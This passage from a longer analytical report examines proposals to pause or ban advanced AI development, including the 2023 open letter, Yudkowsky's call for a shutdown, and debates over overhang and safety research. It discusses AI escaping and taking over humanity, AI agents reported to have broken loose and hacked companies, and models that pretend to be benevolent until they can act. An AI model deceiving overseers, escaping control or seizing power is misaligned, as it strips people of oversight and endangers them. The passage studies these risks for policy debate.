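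Musk's involvement made some people suspect a commercial motive. His foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and in July 2023 he announced his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and institute president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company".

### The critics and the institute's replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" was hype that drew attention away from harms already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them responsible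 for what their products generate.

The institute replied that people could be concerned about both present and future harms, and that it had supported laws against both. Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the current harms, since it called for liability and for watermarking, which they welcomed. But the pause, its main demand, would have done little about those harms, because companies could have kept selling every existing system. The charge of hype is much less convincing now that AI systems match or beat human experts at many intellectual tasks.

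Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats without reaching human-level intelligence. She had argued in her research that systems already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. If she was right, a pause on larger models would also have left some of the catastrophic risk in place.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an MIT event on 13 April that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said the company was not and would not for some time. He added that it was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter ignored. For example,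 OpenAI had just announced plugins, which let developers connect the model to outside data and have it take actions for a user. The institute's suggested compute threshold doesn't answer this objection, because a plugin adds abilities without a large new training run.

Altman agreed with parts of the letter. Business Insider reported that he told the same audience OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it, partly to study its safety. The institute, however, wanted the delay to come before training rather than before release. If OpenAI really had no larger run planned, it could have promised not to start one for six months with little effect on its plans, but it did not.

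Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates doubted that asking "one particular group" to pause would solve the problem. He also asked who could stop and whether every country would agree, as Pringle (2023) reported in *'It won't solve the challenges'*. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, rejected the pause because he expected the research to continue in China.

The letter had asked all labs to pause. The institute thought that very few developers could train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This was probably right in 2023, but it defends only a short pause, because Gates's and Hinton's objection would have become stronger the longer the safety protocols took. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gave a different answer in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). He noted that China already made companies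 get approval for products such as chatbots, so governments could evidently slow AI releases when they wanted to.

Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the pause "not plausibly implementable". In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said that the largest training runs need huge chip facilities that few companies supply and that are visible from space, so governments could require suppliers to check who their big customers were. He admitted that more efficient models, which need less hardware, made the situation "even more scary". This approach is reasonable for a lasting system of control, and later treaty proposals rely on similar measures. But the pause was meant to start immediately, and the United States had neither a register of such facilities nor a regulator with clear authority to stop a training run.

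Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity. He thought they had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. By then Musk had admitted that he had wanted to state his view for the record, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*. Tegmark never expected an immediate pause either. He said his main goal was to let people discuss slowing down without fear of being "branded Luddite scaremongers".

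These remarks support part of Hoffman's charge, since the organiser and the most famous signatory both saw the letter partly as a signal. His claim about lost credibility is less convincing, because two months later many of the developers who had not signed the letter signed a much starker warning.

### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two other leading labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio, Hinton and Gates also signed.

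The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it. Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement hardly had more of the nuance Altman had found lacking in the pause letter, but it didn't need any because it called for no action. Hinton and Gates could accept the danger and still think a pause was the wrong remedy. Supporters of a moratorium could now point out that the people building AI took the risk of extinction seriously, but the statement didn't help them argue for a pause, and no company had agreed to stop.

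Some critics suspected that the companies wanted to make their products look more powerful or to influence the coming regulation. Others repeated the objection about present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. The signatures of academics with no AI company to promote are better evidence of sincere concern than those of the executives.

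### Why no lab paused

No leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and released it in December. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that executives had carried on because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called it a "collective action problem". A lab that stopped alone would lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals, so even a lab that preferred a general pause had reason to continue until it was sure the others would stop.

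The institute believed that the labs were in this position, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. But the letter named no one to bring the companies together, check that they complied or penalise any that didn't. Most of the labs may also have wanted to continue. No leading lab seems to have offered in 2023 to pause if the others did, which would have been an easy way to show it was willing. Their heads publicly supported a slowdown only in 2026.

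Governments acted, but none imposed a moratorium. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, which Aguirre dismissed as "not nearly up to the task". In October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and in March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried politicians anyway.

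In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its newsletter that no pause had happened and that the AI race had intensified, but credited the letter with starting a public conversation about existential risk. Tegmark called himself "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in that respect. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

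In *The Pause Letter*, published a year after the open letter, Aguirre (2024) welcomed the new regulation but wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", and he addressed his demands to lawmakers. The institute was already asking for compulsory registration of large computing facilities and for licences that developers could get only by proving their systems safe. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition lasting until certain conditions were met, instead of a six-month pause.

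## Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide shutdown

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the open letter by calling for an indefinite, worldwide end to large AI training runs. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he expected that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He had come to this view slowly, after first trying to build such an AI himself.

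### From building superintelligence to warning against it

As a teenager, Yudkowsky distrusted anyone who wanted to regulate technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled dividing the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed steam engines and smallpox vaccination. Around 1997, a debate over nanotechnology convinced him that humanity might go extinct, because he thought the technology would be easier to use for attack than for defense. Joy responded to similar fears by calling for relinquishment, but Yudkowsky decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

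In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He soon accepted that a powerful AI might not be benevolent by default, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described design features meant to make one benevolent, or "Friendly". Late in 2002 he concluded that his designs from the 1990s would have been fatal if anyone had managed to build them. As he explained in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), his clever arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake had not reduced that risk. He decided to go no further until he knew that it was safe.

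At first he applied this rule mainly to himself. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, objected in the comments on the essay that making AI safe would probably take longer than building it, so a group that prioritized safety was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that safety was part of an AI's design, not a separate module, and that researchers had to ignore their rivals to see what the problem required. Legg was largely right about the race. DeepMind and its competitors have built increasingly general AI systems, and MIRI has never built a comparable one.

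Yudkowsky (2008) had explained his preference for a technical project in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because a single defector can ruin it. He thought that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. He considered slowing a dangerous technology a difficult majoritarian strategy, and wrote that halting one tended to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

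If AI improved gradually, a majority of Friendly systems might be enough to keep the others in check. But if the first system to pass some threshold improved itself so fast that nothing could catch up, the outcome would depend on that system alone. The first team to finish could then save the world if it was careful or end it if it was careless. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump was more likely, so he wanted the first such AI to be Friendly.

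In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) rejected Joy's approach by name. They expected a restrictive global treaty to be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky still thought civilisation would not make AI friendly on its own and described MIRI's mission as "just go do it".

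By 2022 he had lost hope in that plan. On 1 April he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but it began by stating that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem. That June, in his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky listed more than forty reasons to expect disaster. One was that the world could not simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. Nine months later he asked governments to try anyway. He did not expect them to agree, and called the proposal a last resort after twenty years of looking for alternatives.

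### Why he thought six months was useless

In TIME, Yudkowsky started his argument from the point at which AI becomes smarter than people. He thought nobody could calculate in advance where the critical thresholds were, and a lab might cross one without noticing. Developers therefore could not safely wait until the danger was close before stopping.

He also argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, or about conscious life at all. Developers can't read a model's aims from its "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do much of the alignment research, and Yudkowsky thought just hearing this plan should make a sensible person panic. He added that DeepMind had no plan at all. That claim was unfair to DeepMind's safety researchers, who had published extensively on alignment, though they did not claim to have a solution.

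An AI that does not care about people could kill them without hating them. Yudkowsky and colleagues had explained in 2010 that humans need scarce resources, such as energy, that an AI with different goals might use for something else. In TIME he compared humans fighting a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program much stronger than any human. He argued that the AI would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them. It could use these laboratories to build artificial life and then machines of its own. In the 2008 chapter he had imagined this taking about a week.

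Engineers usually make things safe by studying what went wrong in earlier versions. If the first failure kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it, so engineers would have to succeed on the first try that mattered.

AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and Yudkowsky thought that making a superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Six months would be less than 2% of those 30 years. He also thought the industry could not stop by itself, because many researchers expected others to continue if they quit.

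The 30-year estimate is the weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument, since the time one problem took is poor evidence about another. But he hardly needed it, because a six-month pause would be too short even if alignment took five years. His argument depends much more on whether a superhuman AI would win as easily as he claims. Great intelligence doesn't remove the need for experiments, and an AI that had to test its biological designs repeatedly might give people time to notice. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that a sufficiently capable mind would look for another route when one was blocked. That is plausible for an AI far above human level but less so for one slightly above it.

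### What the shutdown would restrict

Yudkowsky's demands in TIME were:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.
- The closure of all large GPU clusters, the computer farms where developers train the most powerful models.
- A ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would move down over the years as training algorithms became more efficient.
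- Immediate agreements between countries to stop the banned work from moving abroad.
- Tracking of every GPU sold.
- Willingness to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. Governments should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium.
- A public diplomatic position that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

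He considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers would not be allowed to train it on text from the internet or to the point where it started talking or planning. He would drop the exception if it complicated the agreement. He refused to exempt militaries because an AI that nobody can control endangers the army that owns it as much as anyone else. Including militaries would also help show China that the United States was not using the moratorium to get ahead.

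MIRI's later draft treaty proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, that ceiling would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, after five years to stop the ability from becoming available. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed could do that much computation in about three months. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss such a run.

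Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares later responded to this problem by calling for more restrictions. On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book, they support limits on how many advanced AI chips an individual can own. They also support a ban on research, because further breakthroughs might make superintelligence practically impossible to prevent. *Can a technology really be stopped?* adds that better verification would let governments allow more AI services under the ban, since they could check that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger models. Yudkowsky and Soares favour exceptions for medical AI under adequate supervision.

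The TIME article gave no figure for the ceiling, named no organisation to enforce it, and set no condition for lifting the moratorium. Such omissions are normal in a short article, but they left readers with little to argue about except the airstrikes.

### Airstrikes and the charge of advocating violence

A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. Vice covered it under the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others thought he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign the agreement. He replied on Twitter, and a later copy of the TIME article includes his replies as addenda.

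In the addendum of 30 March, he argued that all law ultimately rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise require sanctions or war. He cited George Orwell, who criticised governments for hiding brutal policies behind vague words, and he thought he deserved credit for stating what force his proposal might require, so that others could argue it was too much. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, arguing that people who say they oppose violence don't usually mean that they want to abolish the police. He thought restrictive planning laws were wrong, but he did not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforced them.

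In the addendum of 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a coalition should bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The coalition should announce this well in advance, he wrote, so that a country such as Russia would not build one believing that threatening retaliation would protect it. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

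These replies answer the worst accusations. The TIME article doesn't call for individuals to attack anyone, and being willing to risk nuclear retaliation is different from planning to launch nuclear weapons. But the replies don't refute Vice's headline. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war, which is consistent for someone who expects AI to kill everyone and nuclear war to leave survivors. Critics have since argued that such rhetoric radicalises people whatever its author intends.

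His appeal to lawful force is weaker. A police officer enforces a law that already applies to the suspect, but a country that never signed the agreement is not bound by it. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where Russia and China both have a veto. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak strike as a violation of the Charter. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and some historians think the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme. Yudkowsky did openly advocate violence by states as a last resort, but he had not shown that it would be lawful in the case that mattered most, against a country that hadn't signed.

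Whether bombing a data centre would be justified depends mostly on the odds. Suppose the data centre has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and bombing it removes this danger but has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The strike then lowers the expected loss from 90% of the population to 5%. But if the data centre has only a 2% chance of killing everyone, the strike raises the expected loss from 2% to 5%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept the strike at lower odds of extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Even so, the policy leaves little room for error, since a government would have to act on intelligence about what a foreign data centre was for.

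### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares, a former Google engineer who is MIRI's president, published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, provided developers use anything like current techniques.

The book expands most on the claim that nobody can choose an AI's aims. It describes modern AI as grown, unlike ordinary software, which engineers design part by part. It compares training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced descendants who invented calorie-free sweeteners. A process that rewards one thing can therefore create a mind that wants something else. The second part is a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and defeats humanity, and the third calls for a ban much like the one Yudkowsky proposed in TIME.

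*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, makes the same case as their book more briefly. It uses the board game Go to support the claim that AI will not stop at human level. In about a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself, and each game has a clear result. Work that depends on slow experiments gives much less feedback.

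The book was an immediate bestseller. The actor Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio were among those who praised it, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). US Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026.

Reviewers who took the danger seriously were often unhappy with the book. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thought it was less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and did not fully explain its premises. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that he had once asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of better-connected groups. MIRI answered "moral clarity", whereas Alexander described himself and most people in AI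 safety as uncertain and confused.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that the book offers a chain of thought experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for more evidence for the reason given in TIME, that nobody knows where the thresholds are. They have a point, since nobody can observe an extinction and then prevent it. But evidence about the earlier steps is available, and some has arrived since the book came out. In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues point to AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and hacked other companies in July. These incidents support the claim that developers cannot reliably control what their systems pursue. People survived them and could study them, however, so they don't show that the first serious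 failure will kill everyone.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, gave the most detailed objections in a review and in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. One of MacAskill's main arguments was that developers can test models in a wide variety of situations and correct them before they become dangerous. MIRI's researchers had anticipated this argument in 2010, when they warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop. No test can safely give an AI a real chance to take over the world, so developers have to infer how it would behave in that situation. Tests still help if AI improves gradually, because each model is then only a little more capable than one people have already studied.

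MacAskill expected fairly gradual progress. His best guess was that once AI fully automated AI research, the field would make three to five years of progress in one year. He gave a much larger jump a 10% to 20% chance. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own estimate towards the low end. He wanted many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down.

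Bensinger argued that present alignment work was insufficient, not that it was irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this didn't answer the main question, which was how anyone could be so confident that all such work, even with help from human-level AI, would make no meaningful difference without a global moratorium. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. The second question deserves more weight when governments decide whether to allow development, because everyone's life is at stake. But doubt about whether the work will be enough doesn't establish that disaster is nearly certain, which is the claim in the book's title.

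Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a related criticism. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he thought the first two parts of the book were the best explanation of the risk for a general audience, but he would have told readers to skip the third. He also thought the book ignored important changes that might happen before anyone built a superintelligence. He told Bensinger that much weaker claims would have been enough for most practical decisions, and Bensinger agreed that it would be smart to emphasise those claims much more.

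This was probably a mistake of strategy as well as of argument. A 10% chance of extinction would already be a strong reason for a moratorium, and many more people can believe in 10% than in near-certainty. But the willingness to risk nuclear war does depend on high odds, and by presenting the two together, Yudkowsky made the moratorium seem to need the same confidence. MacAskill described a rich potential donor who equated AI safety with stopping AI and dismissed the whole field as a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that the TIME article was a big factor. This is one anecdote and a guess, but it illustrates how making the most extreme proposal the best-known one can put people off the whole field.

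Soares has not moderated his view. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Meanwhile, a global pause has gained support among less pessimistic people. Alexander supports campaigning for one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. They disagreed in November 2026 about whether campaigners should concentrate on persuading people to stop unilaterally.

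### How Yudkowsky's shutdown differs from Joy's relinquishment

Joy and Yudkowsky both feared that a new technology could destroy humanity and wanted people to stop before building it, but they disagreed about almost everything else.

| | Joy, 2000 | Yudkowsky, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Engineered diseases, nanotechnology and intelligent robots that copy themselves, through accident or malice | A superhuman AI with aims of its own, whoever builds it |
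| What people give up | The pursuit of some kinds of knowledge, which he did not list | Large training runs and large GPU clusters |
| Who must comply | Scientists, companies and governments everywhere | Every country, including its military and whether or not it signs |
| Enforcement | Inspections of laboratories and computer networks, an oath for scientists, and whistleblowers | A compute ceiling, GPU tracking and, if necessary, airstrikes |
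| What would end it | Nothing stated; people would first have to agree on where humanity should be heading | Nothing stated; the argument implies a reliable way to align superhuman AI, perhaps after 30 years or more |

The biggest practical difference is that Joy thought the scarce resource was knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought it was chips. Yudkowsky could target chips only because AI had developed in a way he had not expected. In 2010, he and colleagues suspected that powerful AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, in which case limiting computing power would have done little. Instead, developers made rapid progress by training neural networks on ever more chips, which only a few factories can make. Yudkowsky and Soares's later demand for a research ban brings them closer to Joy, because better algorithms gradually reduce the number of chips needed.

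Joy also worried about who would use a technology, while Yudkowsky thought the builder's intentions hardly mattered. If nobody can control a superhuman AI, a responsible democracy is no safer building one than a dictatorship is, and there is no reason to exempt anyone from a ban. This answers Max More's objection that a ban would disarm responsible developers. But if some developers could control such a system, this answer fails, because a country that obeyed the ban might be dominated by one that did not.

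The proposed airstrikes were Yudkowsky's answer to his own 2008 objection that halting a technology requires everyone to cooperate. He acknowledged in the second addendum that the plan would not be viable if every country had to join voluntarily. A coalition strong enough to force the others to comply would need only the agreement of its own members. This turns an impossible unanimous strategy into a very difficult majoritarian one, but it risks war. Joy proposed inspections and openness, but offered no way to deal with a powerful country that refused. He also had less reason to threaten such a country, since he did not think catastrophe was certain.

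Yudkowsky's moratorium has an implied technical goal, which is easier to describe than Joy's agreement about humanity's future. But he offered no test for when researchers had reached it, and on his own argument they could not build a superintelligence to see what happened. One possible solution is to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. In the 2008 chapter he feared that this would take longer than building AI, but he has since returned to the idea. A moratorium lasting decades would allow time for it.

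## Whether a pause would make AI safer

Even without Yudkowsky's near-certainty, a serious risk of catastrophe could justify a pause, provided that the extra time would lower the risk. Three months before the open letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction had mostly dismissed slowing down without examining it. They treated the political problem of delaying a superhuman AI as hopeless, though they were willing to spend many years on the technical problem of making one safe. Grace favoured slowing down only tentatively, but she wanted people to give the idea proper thought.

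She argued that even a couple of years could matter. Each year of delay gives eight billion people another year, and only a tiny share of that time has to go into useful work on safety or policy for the delay to help. Relations between governments change, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did over Covid in February 2020, so support for a longer delay might grow during a short one.

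In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers at each stage have to learn how to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. If that learning takes a year and the next generation arrives in six months, they fail, however talented they are.

He hopes AI will do much of this safety research, since human specialists are few and slow, but he thinks time would still matter. Suppose AI systems did ten years' worth of human safety research every year. A six-month gap between generations would then allow five years' worth of research, and one more year of delay would add ten. Automation would therefore make each month of delay more valuable, provided the rules let AI work on safety but kept it from putting the same effort into building its successor.

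Carlsmith prefers checks at every new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass them, to one long pause followed by a return to the race. He expects the first few years of delay to help most, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He accepts that delay has drawbacks, including the loss of AI's benefits while people wait.

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, hosted a debate on pausing AI that brought together many of the objections. Scott Alexander summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023). All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but none defended the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. Some wanted a pause just before AI became dangerous, some wanted a pause until a regulator was ready, and some wanted a total stop. Nora Belrose, then at the AI research group EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will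 Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose expected a pause to create a compute overhang, meaning a buildup of unused computing power. Most proposals did not restrict chip development, partly because GPUs have many other uses. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If this continued through a ten-year pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much by the end, and developers could use all of that improvement at once.

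She thought almost all the danger from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability, after which researchers could no longer rely on well-tested models to help them check a slightly stronger one.

The size of the jump depends heavily on how governments design the pause. Take a six-year cap that holds training runs at the size of the largest one so far. For algorithms, Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation required for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Over six years, or 72 months, the two kinds of progress come to:

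Hardware: 2^(6 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 5.3

Algorithms: 2^(72 ÷ 8) = 512

Under a fixed cap, developers can use better algorithms as they appear, so models improve gradually and only the hardware gain, a factor of 5.3, is left for when the cap ends. But this also means that the cap does much less to slow AI. If governments instead lower the cap to cancel out better algorithms, as Yudkowsky proposed, while researchers keep inventing them, developers get the gains from both algorithms and hardware when the cap ends, a jump of 512 × 5.3, or about 2,700.

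These factors measure effective computation, which is the size of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that training runs grow fivefold a year. With the same progress in algorithms, effective computation would grow about 14-fold a year without a pause. A jump of 5.3 times therefore equals seven or eight months of ordinary progress, and a jump of 2,700 times equals about three years. Even after the larger jump, AI would be about three years behind where it would have been without a pause, but three years of progress would arrive in a single training run.

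All this assumes that developers spend no more than before on the chips for their largest run. If they doubled that spending every year, perhaps to serve customers with existing models, and then switched all the chips to training, hardware alone would contribute a factor of 64 × 5.3, or about 340. Limits on chip production would prevent most of this increase, and lifting the cap in steps would spread it over time.

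| Rule during the six years | Spending on chips | Jump in effective computation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training runs | Level | 5.3 times |
| Fixed cap on training runs | Doubles every year | About 340 times |
| Fixed cap, and factories may only replace old chips | As much as the rule allows | 5.3 times |
| Fixed cap, and factories make no new AI chips | None | Roughly none |
| Ceiling that falls as algorithms improve | Level | About 2,700 times |
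| Fixed cap, lifted over three further years | Level | Six half-yearly steps of about 1.5 times |

The steps in the last row close the whole gap, including the part added by three more years of better chips. Belrose objected that during any phase-out, the hardware developers could legally use would improve faster than it would have naturally. In this example it improves by a factor of about 2.3 a year, against 1.3 for chips alone. But training runs were growing fivefold a year before the pause, mostly because companies spent more, so the phase-out is still slower than that. With a falling ceiling, returning no faster than the old pace would take about six more years, the same length as the pause itself. Belrose also doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule, which is probably the harder problem.

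For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of such a jump. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 and began rising rapidly again only in 1963, after jet engines developed for aircraft had become available to private buyers. Heninger suggested that governments rarely lift a ban completely, that investors and skilled people leave a restricted field, and that a pause would reduce demand for chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that developers also need research, staff and supporting software to catch up, all of which take time to rebuild.

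A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI might differ from the other technologies because its bottleneck could be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. Since 2025, companies have shifted towards extra computation when people use a model. This gives the reply some support, because a cap on training alone would still leave companies good reasons to buy better chips. Overhang is a strong argument against a fixed-term cap that ends overnight, but a weak one against an indefinite ban or a pause that also limits chips.

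### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Belrose also argued that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing new to study. She treated the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers had no general-purpose AI to test, so they relied mostly on theory, much of which she thought had misled the field. Useful methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, arrived with language models. She believed GPT-4 was already about as aligned as it could be, so further work on it would teach researchers little.

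Commenters disputed her account of the history and her optimism. Daniel Filan thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had anticipated part of modern alignment research. Others raised MIRI's old worry that a model might only pretend to share people's aims.

Belrose answered this worry in her essay by noting that developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, which nobody can do with the connections in a brain. She expected the training algorithm, which adjusts the whole network, to remove a secret plan to kill people because such a plan would not improve the model's scores.

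Access to the weights doesn't settle whether training will produce an honest model, however. The algorithm adjusts the weights according to the model's outputs on training examples, and a model whose only goal is to pass training can produce the same outputs as one whose goal is to help. Belrose expected training to favour the simpler, honest model, but that prediction needs evidence.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how researchers' optimism about alignment faded after a series of incidents, especially the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The incidents count against Belrose's view that alignment was going well, but they support her claim that researchers learn from stronger models, because GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to cause such incidents.

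Her objection is therefore weaker the later a pause starts. If everyone had stopped in March 2023, researchers would have had to study dangerous behaviour in a model that could do little harm. A pause that began in late 2026 would leave them with far more capable systems, whose misbehaviour they still cannot reliably explain by examining the weights. Those systems would probably give them enough to study for several years.

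A pause would do net harm in this way only if developers also caught up very quickly afterwards. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that many people who raise the objection expect only a couple of years between the first really informative models and superintelligence. Researchers would lose time with those models only if the rebound after a pause took months rather than years. A jump worth three years of progress could shorten that time, but one worth seven or eight months probably could not.

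A pause could also let safety teams train stronger models under supervision. But Belrose observed that many advances in alignment also make models more useful, so an exemption for safety research could let capabilities advance too. Her objection is strongest against an early or very long halt without exemptions, and much weaker against a pause of a few years at the level of AI in 2026.

### If only some developers pause

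Supporters in the 2023 debate mostly wanted an international pause. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, for example, Bensinger (2023) backed a limit on large training runs under a multinational agreement. Belrose thought campaigners were more likely to get a pause in one or a few Western countries. The least cautious researchers would then work for laboratories abroad, perhaps remotely, and other governments would try to get ahead. As AI improved abroad, the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift the pause hastily. Commenters defended a national pause as a stop-gap on the way to a global one, and Belrose asked whether it would be worse than no pause if the global one never came.

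Whether other developers would join a pause depends on what each expects to gain by continuing. Carlsmith illustrates this with hypothetical odds for two rivals, each of which trusts its own safety work more than the other's. Each expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

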